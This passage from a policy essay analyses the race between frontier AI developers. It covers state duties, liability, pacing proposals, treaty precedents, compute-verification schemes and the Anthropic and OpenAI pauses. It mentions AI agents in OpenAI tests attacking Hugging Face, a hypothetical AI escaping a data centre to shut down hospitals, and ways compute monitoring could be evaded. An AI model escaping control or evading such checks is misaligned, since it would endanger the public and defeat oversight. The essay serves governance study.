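If companies already treated the race as a problem, states might have less need to step in. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked for evidence of this in public documents from 200 companies. They took the 100 largest in the world by market value and 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000, then checked whether each acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the Delphi study.

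None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics. An estimated 0.9 per cent of the largest 1,000 did, with an interval from 0 to 4.9, but that estimate comes from a single company. It was one of 100 chosen at random to represent the 900 ranked below the top 100, so it counts as nine. Thirteen of the 100 largest develop general-purpose models themselves, including Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of those thirteen acknowledged that AI might discriminate unfairly.

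This does not show that companies are doing nothing. Saeri and colleagues measured what companies say, which may differ from what they do. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was for. The sample did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek because their shares were not publicly traded when the researchers chose it. The researchers searched for documents in early 2026. Several months later, Amodei and Altman called for pacing, so at least two frontier developers have since acknowledged the race, though not in the kind of document the study examined.

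Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies left to choose which risks to report tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to everyone else. Legal requirements can change this. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British law that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. After the law took effect, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. A reporting rule for AI would probably do less about the race between AI companies, because a company can measure its own emissions but not how much it pushes its rivals to hurry.

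### The legal duty to prevent harm

International law already gives states a duty to prevent some harms that private actors cause. Under a standard called due diligence, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously damage other states. A state that took every sensible precaution has met this standard even if something goes wrong, but one that ignored the risk cannot excuse itself by pointing out that a company did the damage. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters blew up under British warships. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but ruled against Albania because it must have known about them and had not warned anyone.

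On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) calls it authoritative but not binding. The Court found that states must act with due diligence to protect the climate, which includes regulating private companies. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* says these duties come from customary law and human rights law as well as climate treaties. Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* explains that a state that fails to regulate emissions may be committing an "internationally wrongful act". Three weeks earlier, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone into more detail about companies. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life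 of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, that court told states to pass laws requiring companies to act with due diligence too.

The climate opinion does not itself apply to AI, because the Court considered only existing duties concerning greenhouse gases and said it could not anticipate future law. Its reasoning may still apply, because due diligence is a general standard and customary law is not limited to the climate. The duty to prevent harm would fairly naturally cover an AI system that escaped from a data centre in one country and shut down hospitals in another.

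It is hard to say what reasonable care requires. Climate treaties set goals, and a huge scientific literature links emissions to damage. The Court thought scientists could even work out how much each state had contributed, although one of its judges, Georg Nolte, cautioned that science cannot establish how wrongful a state's conduct was. AI has no such agreed goal, and nobody can calculate how much the United States or China contributes to the race. But a vague standard can still be clearly violated. If the heads of several frontier developers warn publicly that their industry is moving too fast for safety, a government that does not even ask to see their test results has not taken reasonable care.

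*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human survival, even if governments object that nobody knows whether it will cause a catastrophe. The paper bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone action against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. Its claim that the principle is part of general international law is the more doubtful part of the argument, because lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content, as the paper acknowledges, and its best-known applications are environmental. The right to life is a firmer basis, because states are already expected under human rights law to protect people from serious threats that they know about, though it covers people within a state's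 own jurisdiction more clearly than people abroad, who may face the same danger.

### Whether a small share is an excuse

Urgenda, an environmental organisation, sued the Dutch government for doing too little about climate change. The government argued that it could do little, since the Netherlands produces well under one per cent of the world's emissions. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It reasoned that no reduction is negligible, because the world can emit only a limited amount before it passes a given temperature, and every cut leaves more of that budget. It added that if a small share were an excuse, any country could avoid doing its part by pointing to the others.

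The argument about the budget works because climate risk is additive, so it applies to AI only if AI risk is additive too. With weakest-link risk, a country could regulate its own developers perfectly and achieve nothing while one careless company kept racing elsewhere. If the risk falls only once three of five developers hold back, what a government can achieve depends on how many of the five are in its country. One law could achieve the whole reduction if three are there, but a government with only one is in much the same position as a lone developer.

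The argument about excuses depends less on the kind of risk, but it applies only to a country that could help and hopes nobody will notice if it doesn't. A country whose restraint would change nothing is not shirking, though it might still have a duty to help organise the others.

In any case, the countries that matter most cannot claim that their influence is too small to count. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI are all American, so the United States has far more influence over the AI race than the Netherlands has over the climate. Even the Netherlands would struggle to claim that it hardly matters to AI, because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

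### Rules for products and rules for the race

A law can make each model safer without making developers less eager to finish first. The table compares several instruments by how directly they affect this race.

| Instrument | What it acts on | Does it still pay to be first? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Each model and how people use it | Yes, with any model that meets the rules |
| California and New York laws | Each large developer's safety plans and incidents | Yes |
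| Legal protection for best practice | How a model compares with the safest ones | Yes, but matching the safest rival pays too |
| Shared residual liability | What every developer loses in anyone's disaster | Less, because haste makes a shared bill more likely |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | How soon a new model can help to build the next | Less, because a lead grows more slowly |
| Limits tied to safety progress | Whether anyone may train or use a more capable model | Only up to the limit |

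The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but the public cannot see these reports. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the New York State Assembly's version of the RAISE Act goes further by requiring developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate steps against unreasonable risks of a disaster. It defines a disaster as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can sue developers that do not comply.

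Laws like these affect competition a little, because no company can get ahead by skipping a step required of everyone. But companies can still compete on everything else, including how fast they train their next model. They may also follow only the letter of the law. thezvi reports that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy.

*AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*, by Congressman Liccardo, proposes using competition instead of restraining it. A federal centre would identify the industry's best safety practices, and a model that matched them would be protected from liability under state law for the kind of risk those practices address. The centre would raise the standard as companies improved. This could reward safety much as the market rewards speed. But the best practice in a reckless industry may still be reckless,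 and the scheme wouldn't stop developers from all rushing equally. Companies would also stop paying for some of the harm they caused.

Shared residual liability makes companies pay for harm they did not cause. Askell and colleagues pointed out that ordinary liability deters a company less when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Under a shared scheme, the developer at fault would pay until its money ran out, and the other frontier developers would split some or all of the rest. Similarly, if an accident at an American nuclear plant costs more than the plant's insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute.

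Each developer would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety. In the two-lab example with additive risk, a lab gains by racing against a rival that holds back if it would lose 500 in a catastrophe, but not if it would lose more than 750. A scheme that added more than 250 to each lab's losses, whichever lab was at fault, would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Adding more than 1,500 would give a lab reason to hold back even if its rival raced. With weakest-link risk, no added loss would give it that reason, because its restraint would not make a catastrophe any less likely if its rival raced.

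Careful companies would object, with some justification, to paying for harm caused by careless ones. They could respond by sharing safety methods and reporting dangerous conduct, which is largely what the scheme is meant to encourage. But the threat of liability depends on people being left to sue and companies to pay, so it suits disasters that would bankrupt one company better than those that would destroy a society.

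### Amodei's proposals to Congress

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for American legislation. Three concern individual companies and their models: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. They would reach further than most current rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the assessments would cover training and internal use as well as public releases, and that state agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests.

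The other two principles would affect the race itself. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Amodei fears a loop in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and he compares the wait to "a control rod", the device that slows a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). The last principle would let the government block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety.

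A waiting period that applies to everybody sets each company back much less than waiting alone. Each developer's wait would start when it finished its own model, so the leader would stay ahead but could not extend its lead as quickly. Anthropic plans to try a waiting period by itself, which InfoCom says will last only 14 days. A first trial might be short for other reasons, but the gap is what one would expect if a company is willing to wait longer when its rivals have to wait too. Amodei also welcomed the voluntary White House Accord, but he warned that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. He was in effect describing a weakest-link risk, which is a strong reason to prefer laws to promises.

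The wait would limit the speed of the loop but still leave room for it to accelerate. If each generation of models needs help from the one before, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. A developer that now takes six months per generation could therefore still double or triple its pace. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, similarly complained that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The final principle could do more, depending on where Congress set the limits.

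Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that anyone can set those limits well. They argue that regulators do not know how to reliably judge how dangerous a model could become, so companies might continue much as before, but with official approval. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until federal rules are in place. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

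### Governments that are racing too

A government that is trying to win the AI race is a strange choice to regulate it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that federal legislation has largely stalled. According to InfoCom, Trump has also cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

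This shows that the United States is unwilling to slow down, at least under its current president, but not that it is unable to. Refusing to act on a duty does not remove it. The refusal is also not permanent, since Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have supported legislation, though they would still face a hostile White House.

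A more serious version of the worry is that a state which regulates alone would lose ground to a careless rival. If that made a disaster more likely, the state might have no duty to slow down. How much ground it would lose depends on its lead. Amodei argues that the United States can be more careful if it also keeps chips and chip-making equipment out of China, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills on such controls. thezvi thinks the American lead is even larger than Amodei does. A government that believes either of them has less excuse for not regulating its companies. But the controls may make it harder for the United States to win China's trust, because they are meant to hold China back.

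The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about arms races. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe races to the bottom on safety as an old and common problem. American steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and early airlines cut corners to compete, because other people bore most of the cost of accidents. The races ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI is no exception and that governments can use the usual methods, such as inspections, liability and labelling. They also don't think that talk of a race with China has obviously held back regulation, since American state legislatures considered hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone.

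Narayanan and Kapoor's history supports the claim that states can end a race between companies, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, for two reasons. They worry mainly about how people deploy AI and much less about a race to develop it, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of OpenAI's internal tests. Regulators also learned how to make steamboats safe over decades of explosions, each of which left most of the country unharmed. If the first serious AI accident might be irreversible, regulators cannot count on learning the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such a sudden catastrophe is unlikely, because AI spreads through the economy slowly and people keep control of it along the way. The dispute is therefore more about what AI can do than about what governments can do. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where states have the strongest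 reasons to race.

A government can also regulate AI at home before it reaches an agreement with anyone else. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when AI above a certain capability level appears in a given jurisdiction, and suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog quotes a claim that the US government could already require such pacing with very little preparation, and objects that no existing law allows it. If the commenter is right, the president may be unable to act alone, but Congress can pass a law that allows it.

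Some legislators worry that lawmaking is too slow. In September 2026, a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves at once. It added that this was no replacement for action by state, federal or international authorities. That seems right, because a legislature's slowness gives it a reason to ask companies for help in the meantime but does not transfer its duty to them.

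### Rules that suit the largest companies

Regulation, like an industry agreement, can protect large companies from smaller competitors. To avoid this, California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from some provisions. But startups dispute that these exemptions keep their costs down, according to Lawfare.

Large companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework was much more specific about preemption, which would stop American states from passing their own laws, than about how to measure risk or who would assess it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic drafted a bill that would let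 the government block a model only if it threatened more than a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Amodei's essay the following month was much stricter. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he thought complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank, agreed with many of them but did not believe the company would fight for them. He pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did not attempt any of the sensible things in Amodei's essay.

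Suspicions like these are good reasons for legislators to write the rules themselves, pay the inspectors from public funds, and refuse to trade away state laws for vague federal ones. They don't justify having no rules, since the largest companies also gain the most from an unregulated race. Bullock suggested testing what Anthropic really wants by writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking the company to say publicly whether it supports it.

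## The case for international institutions

Even the strictest American law would not bind a developer in China. Each government can therefore give the same excuse as the companies, that it would slow its own developers if it could be sure the other side would do the same. On one view, this problem calls for an international institution. It could be a body with authority over states or, more modestly, one that states set up to check that each keeps its commitments. No such body exists for AI, so anyone who thinks it should have the duty to act must also say who should create it.

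### What the body would have to do

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that international norms and institutions require a sufficiently shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, the technical means to monitor whether actors cross it, and the political means to credibly punish those that do. They caution that even meeting all these requirements does not guarantee success.

The definition matters because governments that fear different dangers will want different limits. A government that fears losing control of an AI system might want to cap training, while one that mainly fears terrorists might care more about stopping people from copying powerful models and not mind how fast its own developers go. The limit also has to be something inspectors can measure, and they may be able to measure how much computing went into training a model, though they cannot measure whether it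 is "dangerous" in general.

As with companies, monitoring may be enough to sustain an agreement between two states in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma there also has to be a penalty for breaking it. States can monitor and punish one another without a world government.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most importantly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each had a reason to let the others bear the cost until the treaty changed that incentive.

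The first was a ban on trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty. A ban like this becomes more powerful as more states join. Suppose each of five states gains 15 by staying out of an agreement, but loses 6 for every member that refuses to trade with it. With two members, a state still gains 3 by staying out, but with three it loses 3, so the remaining two do better to join.

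Poorer states also got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 richer members paid into a fund that covered the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India stayed out at first, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed to create the fund.

Finally, members could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. For chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone if it includes most of the developing members and most of the others. The original treaty only called for halving the use of the main CFCs, but within five years the members had agreed that industrial countries would stop producing them by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals.

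The treaty addressed an easier problem than an AI agreement would. Industry found affordable substitutes for most uses of CFCs, and the American government estimated that cutting them would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. The United States was therefore like a lab in the two-lab example that would lose more than 2,000 in a catastrophe, and so does better by holding back regardless of what its rival does. Neither the American nor the Chinese government behaves as if it thinks holding back on AI would benefit it regardless of what the other does.

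### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer parallel to AI because it restrained two military rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, which they cut to one in 1974. Each side feared that it would have to build more missiles if the other could shoot them down, and that a well-defended rival might be tempted to strike first.

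No authority stood above the two countries. Each monitored the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. A joint commission discussed suspected breaches. Through this arrangement, the United States detected at least one serious violation, a huge radar in Siberia that it found by satellite in 1983. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and later dismantled it.

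Either side could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001, saying it needed defences against other states and terrorists, and left in June 2002. The treaty lasted only as long as both parties wanted it, but they wanted it for 30 years. A temporary agreement could still be very useful for pacing AI, since Amodei hopes to gain only a year or two.

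### Where AI is different

CFCs drift into the air, where scientists can measure them, so a breach of the ban can be detected without entering a factory. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air samples from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. Training an AI model releases nothing so distinctive, although a large data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much power and cooling.

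AI also changes faster than the technologies either treaty covered. The missile treaty took about two and a half years to negotiate, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear. Developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, three years of progress would have the same effect as raising a fixed limit on computing power more than twentyfold. An AI agreement would therefore need adjustable limits even more than the Montreal Protocol did.

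AI's military value also makes international agreement harder. Armed forces used CFCs to clean electronics and cool ships, but other chemicals could eventually do those jobs. The missile defences of 1972 worked so poorly that neither side stood to lose much by giving them up. But armed forces expect AI to help with almost everything, and a state that cheated successfully might gain an advantage its rival could not reverse.

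An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, and two governments can negotiate more easily than 190. But a trade ban works best when a country outside the agreement faces a large group of members, and no third country could put that kind of pressure on either the United States or China.

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. In the week that the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, it tightened these controls to limit what Chinese companies could rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also wanted American labs to keep their lead. These controls resemble the Montreal trade measures but give China no incentive to accept limits, because they would apply whether or not it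 did. For the controls to work like the Montreal measures, the United States would have to lift them, at least partly, once China joined an agreement and admitted inspectors. China will have less reason to accept that offer as it learns to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the best American chips they could legally buy, because China was trying to build its own supply.

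### A draft agreement and how to check it

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with four main rules:

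- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 needed in 2022.
- Developers may carry out somewhat smaller training runs, but inspectors monitor them.
- Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, must keep it in a registered and monitored facility.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

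People could keep using existing models. The rules on chips and training support each other, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. The research ban exists because a cap on computing becomes less effective as methods improve. It is also the most intrusive rule, since it restricts what scientists may study.

This is a halt to frontier development, which goes much further than pacing. A pacing agreement could monitor chips in the same way but set the limit near the current frontier and raise it as safety work progressed. A higher limit would also be easier to enforce. Suppose a country has a million H100s and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁴ calculations in about three days, but would need nearly ten months to perform 10²⁶.

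*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways states could check compliance with such rules. A state that defeated one would still have to get past the others. One method relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A device on the network cables could record the traffic between chips, and inspectors could later repeat a random sample of the work to see whether it matched what the operator had declared. If one per cent of the work were undeclared, 300 random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including some of it.

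Inspectors cannot use samples to detect chips they do not know exist, and people can copy a finished model or a new training method without leaving any trace in a data centre. These methods also cannot show that a model is safe. Inspectors might confirm that a developer stayed below the limit, but the limit could be in the wrong place. Baker and colleagues also say that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Good verification is therefore lacking partly because of too little investment, which either government could remedy without waiting for the other.

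### Where the talks stand

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the talks left out chip export controls. The presidents approved the dialogue and the alert channel in Washington a few days later, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

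As of 17 November, the US and Chinese governments had still not announced a date for their next AI talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN then reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both sides had confirmed the talks for 27 November. As of 4 December, neither government appeared to have said publicly whether they had taken place.

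According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. That would help define the problem. The alert channel could also prevent a crisis if, for example, an AI agent from one country shut down a hospital in the other and the victims took it for an attack. But EconoTimes found no public explanation of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

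Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Nothing the two countries have announced limits how fast they develop AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested in VOA's report that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

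In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can set limits, inspect anyone or deal with military AI. The panel summarises research on the opportunities and risks of AI but does not tell governments what to do. It could help states agree on the problem, as scientific assessments did for ozone.

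The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 to 2. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations.

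### Who has to create the body

The regress objection is that assigning the duty to an international institution seems only to postpone the question, since no existing body can restrain the race. Somebody would have to create the institution, and only the racing states could make it effective. If they cannot cooperate to slow down, it is hard to see how they could cooperate to build a body that would make them slow down. Adding another body to organise the negotiations would raise the same problem again.

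Creating an international body may be easier than slowing down without one. A state that slows down alone may fall behind, but a state that negotiates can keep developing AI until the agreement takes effect. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a missile treaty while both were still building weapons. Rivals also created the Montreal Protocol without a higher authority ordering them to, although the UN's environment programme brought them together.

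A better reply is that a state can, on its own, fulfil a duty to negotiate in good faith. It cannot create an agreement alone, but it can make a serious offer, answer the other side's proposals and be willing to change its position. International law already recognises this difference. In a 1931 case between Lithuania and Poland, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that an obligation to negotiate does not include an obligation to reach an agreement. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, added in 1969 that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not if a party refuses to consider changing its position.

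In 1996, the same court interpreted the Non-Proliferation Treaty as requiring states to bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion, which no state can do alone. A similar duty for AI would bring the regress back, but the duty to try does not, because each state can act on it immediately.

No treaty imposes even a duty to try on states developing AI, so the duty would have to be moral or follow from the general duty of due diligence. Such a duty can still satisfy the ability condition. If a serious American offer raised the chance of an agreement by only five percentage points, and an agreement would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent, the offer would lower the expected risk by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 percentage points. A rival could use the talks to learn secrets or to discourage Congress from passing a law, but a state can protect its secrets and pass its own laws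 while it negotiates, so these drawbacks are much smaller than those of unilateral restraint.

Any state can claim good faith, so the duty needs a test. A state that means to reach an agreement would say what limit it could accept and what it would need to see from the other side. It would pay for research on verification, share the results, and perhaps let foreign inspectors test their methods at one of its data centres. By this standard, the United States and China have done little in public, though either could do more now without the other's permission. The United States has proposed an alert system but rejected global regulation in advance. China praises cooperation but has not publicly proposed a limit on its own frontier developers.

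### The danger of a powerful body

An international body strong enough to restrain the countries leading in AI might also protect their advantage. A treaty that stopped development today would keep other countries from catching up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew a similar complaint, because it let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire any. Xi warned in July 2026 that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Poorer countries would have more reason to join if the leaders shared the benefits of their models, much as richer countries paid for the switch from CFCs.

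Abuse of power is a more serious worry. A body that monitors the world's AI chips could learn commercial and military secrets, or decide which companies and governments may use the most important technology of the time. A state that captured that body would gain great influence. Baker and colleagues themselves call for safeguards against abuse and concentrated power.

States could reduce the danger by limiting inspectors to counting chips and reporting what they find, and leaving members to decide how to respond. A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's would stop either rich or poor countries from tightening the rules alone. With an expiry date, the body's powers would lapse unless members renewed them. A right to leave would also protect members from abuse, but the easier it is to leave, the less a state's rivals can rely on its promise to hold back. The missile treaty ended through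 such a withdrawal.

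## Whether one actor's restraint lowers the risk

A developer that slows down on its own might lower the risk in three ways. Its own systems may become less dangerous. If it leads the field, rivals that learn from it may also slow down because they have less to copy. Its example may also persuade other companies to be more careful, or make it harder for governments to do nothing. But if its rivals don't slow down, the least careful of them may take the lead and the risk may rise.

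The balance between these effects determines whether the risk is additive, falling each time another competitor holds back, or weakest-link, falling only when all of them do. Some evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of their work without assurance that others would do the same.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

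Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026, in an update that Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the policy's most significant yet. The company would no longer have to pause if it believed it did not lead its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post, describes how the new rule would work if Anthropic had a two-month lead and its evidence of safety no longer held. The company would have to delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it had used up the two months. Anthropic separately promised to follow stricter, industry-wide recommendations whenever it could be confident that other relevant developers were following them. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix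 of commitments related to competitors.

The main argument against pausing alone in the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that developers face a collective action problem. Society cares about the total risk from all developers. If one paused while others with weak protections kept training models, the others "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

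In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests of dangerous capabilities had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need. RAND, a research organisation, had said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly.

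A safeguard that nobody can build is, if anything, a reason not to train the model that needs it. The ambiguity and the missing safeguards support Anthropic's decision to keep training only if the collective action problem is real, meaning that other developers would train such a model anyway, and less carefully. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive made the same point to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

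The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* takes this argument seriously but objects that it shows only that a long pause could backfire, not that a delay of a few weeks would, or that a developer well ahead of its rivals would lose its position by testing for longer. Anthropic's new rule allows for a pause when the company is well ahead, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is. If every developer adopted the rule, only the leader would have to pause, and only until the next company caught up. Three evenly matched developers would all carry on, however dangerous their models, unless each was confident that the others were following the stricter recommendations.

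The change also made Anthropic's promises less credible. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author took significant responsibility for the change and noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The author conceded that many people had nonetheless understood the policy as a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know how likely others are to keep holding back, and it now has a reason to lower its estimate.

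### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. At a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a downside, but that it was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it had paused without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. Anthropic had thought this kind of unilateral restraint unwise in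 February.

The pauses may have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than they would be for a company with chips to spare. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI could use any chips that a pause freed from training to serve paying customers.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier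 work to projects such as alignment. From then on, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

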